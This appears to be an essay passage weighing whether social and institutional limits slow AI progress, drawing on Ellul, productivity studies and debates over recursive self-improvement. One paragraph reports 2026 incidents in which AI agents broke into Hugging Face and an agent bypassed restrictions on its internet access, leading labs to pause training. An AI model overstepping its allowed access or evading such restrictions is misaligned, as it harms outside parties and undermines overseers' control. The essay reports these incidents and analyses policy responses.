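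Adopting AI can speed up coding more than it speeds up the release of finished software. A study by He and colleagues found 802 developers submitting pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. But Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

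A simple calculation shows how these figures could fit together. Suppose that coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while testing, review and planning take as long as before. A release then needs

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, so developers can release software 1.3 times as often. Even if coding took no time at all, they could release it only about 1.6 times as often.

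Ellul identified a shortage of programmers as the main human limit on computing. AI is now easing that shortage, and the delay has moved to the people who check programs, decide what to build and choose what to install. This supports his general point that fast fields have to wait for slow ones. But the delay may be temporary, because AI could also learn to test and review software.

Productivity statistics cannot yet show whether social limits are slowing AI. Companies that adopt a major technology first spend time on training and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly do not count as output. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the lack of an economy-wide effect from AI is consistent with both slow integration and the early part of a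 J-curve.

### Can one laboratory run away by itself?

Slow diffusion is a much weaker objection to runaway AI progress than to rapid economic change. An intelligence explosion could begin in a single company whose employees already use the newest systems every day. The AI Futures Project argues that AI laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI, and have every reason to adopt it immediately. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026) repeats a report that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models. At about the same time, most American businesses were not using AI.

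Code is only part of research, so this figure is weak evidence of how strong the feedback loop is. But it does show that the long delays typical of hospitals and factories need not apply inside an AI company.

The public might not notice an acceleration at first. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a possible future in which automated research greatly speeds up the growth of AI capabilities while most people and policymakers see little change. Commentators would say that the promised revolution had failed to arrive. Evidence of slow adoption would then be accurate, but it would not show that AI progress itself was slow.

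Slow diffusion would not necessarily soften the effects either. As with Ellul's hospitals, a constant delay postpones an acceleration without slowing it, so society would have more time to prepare but would still have to absorb the change just as quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor think recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Some knowledge also comes only from using a system. Self-driving cars took over two decades to improve as they gathered data on real roads, partly because developers could not safely put unreliable cars everywhere at once. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed human players within hours.

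The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI's slowness reflects inefficient learning from data, which AI research could improve. This is a good answer for skills that AI can learn from existing records, but it is less convincing for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as whether a drug will cause harm after five years.

The two camps summarised their disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

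### What laboratories need from everyone else

AI laboratories still depend on the rest of society. They need customers to pay for their chips, communities to accept their data centres, and skilled people willing to work for them. If firms adopt AI slowly, revenue grows slowly, and investors may stop paying for new data centres. This may be why AI companies now help customers change how they work. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers.

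The stronger the software feedback loop, the less this dependence matters. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, laboratories must keep adding staff and chips, and slow adoption elsewhere would eventually slow research too. If the loop became strong enough, a company could make rapid progress with the chips it already had. Customers, voters and grid operators would then affect the outcome only if they acted within months.

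Social limits can sometimes take effect quickly, as the Texas pause on connecting data centres showed. But the pause held back new sites, and a software explosion could happen in existing ones. Employees could have a more direct effect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. A laboratory can replace a few unhappy researchers, but it would struggle to continue if hundreds refused to work, at least until AI could do their jobs.

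### Limits that people set on purpose

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their most advanced work, though they had the chips and electricity to continue. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training that involved tool use for its most capable models.

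These pauses were limits in Ivan Illich's sense, boundaries that people set when they could go further. They also fit Ellul's expectation that malfunctions would accumulate until people had to stop and repair them. Ellul thought the technical system could not correct its errors at the source, but in these cases the companies detected failures and changed their training.

The effect on the pace of progress was probably small. If AI software became three times as efficient each year, stopping all work on it for two weeks would leave it about 4% less efficient than it would otherwise have been, and OpenAI did not stop all work. The companies also planned to resume work once they had better safeguards. Ellul would probably have called this maintenance, since he wanted limits to come from a decision about how people should live.

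Other proposals go further. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that this was necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe the project's scenario, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Economic growth in the scenario would still roughly double every year.

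Such an agreement would directly limit the process that drives runaway progress, whereas a shortage of copper or transformers limits it only indirectly. But it would be much harder to maintain than a physical limit, because any participant with enough chips could break it. If only one company pauses, its competitors can use the time to catch up.

Whether people can set such limits is also the main dispute about Ellul. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) calls technological determinism a "standard charge" against him. This is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, for example, groups Ellul with Martin Heidegger because both treat technology as an autonomous force. Feenberg argues that public pressure can change how people design technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject determinism, and base their hopes on the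 many points at which people can influence how AI is used.

Ellul denied that people were robots. In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he said that events would follow his description only if people gave up their responsibility for values. But the charge that he saw people as robots is understandable, because he also wrote in 1977 that people make choices only within the technical system, never about its overall direction.

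Elwell applies Ellul's theory to AI and expects general AI to strengthen the power and control of large organisations, because they develop the technology for their own purposes and are best placed to exploit it. On this reading, bureaucracy may speed up AI adoption, contrary to Ellul's claim that it gets in the way. An organisation that takes years to let its doctors rely on AI for diagnosis might introduce it much sooner to monitor how long they spend with each patient.
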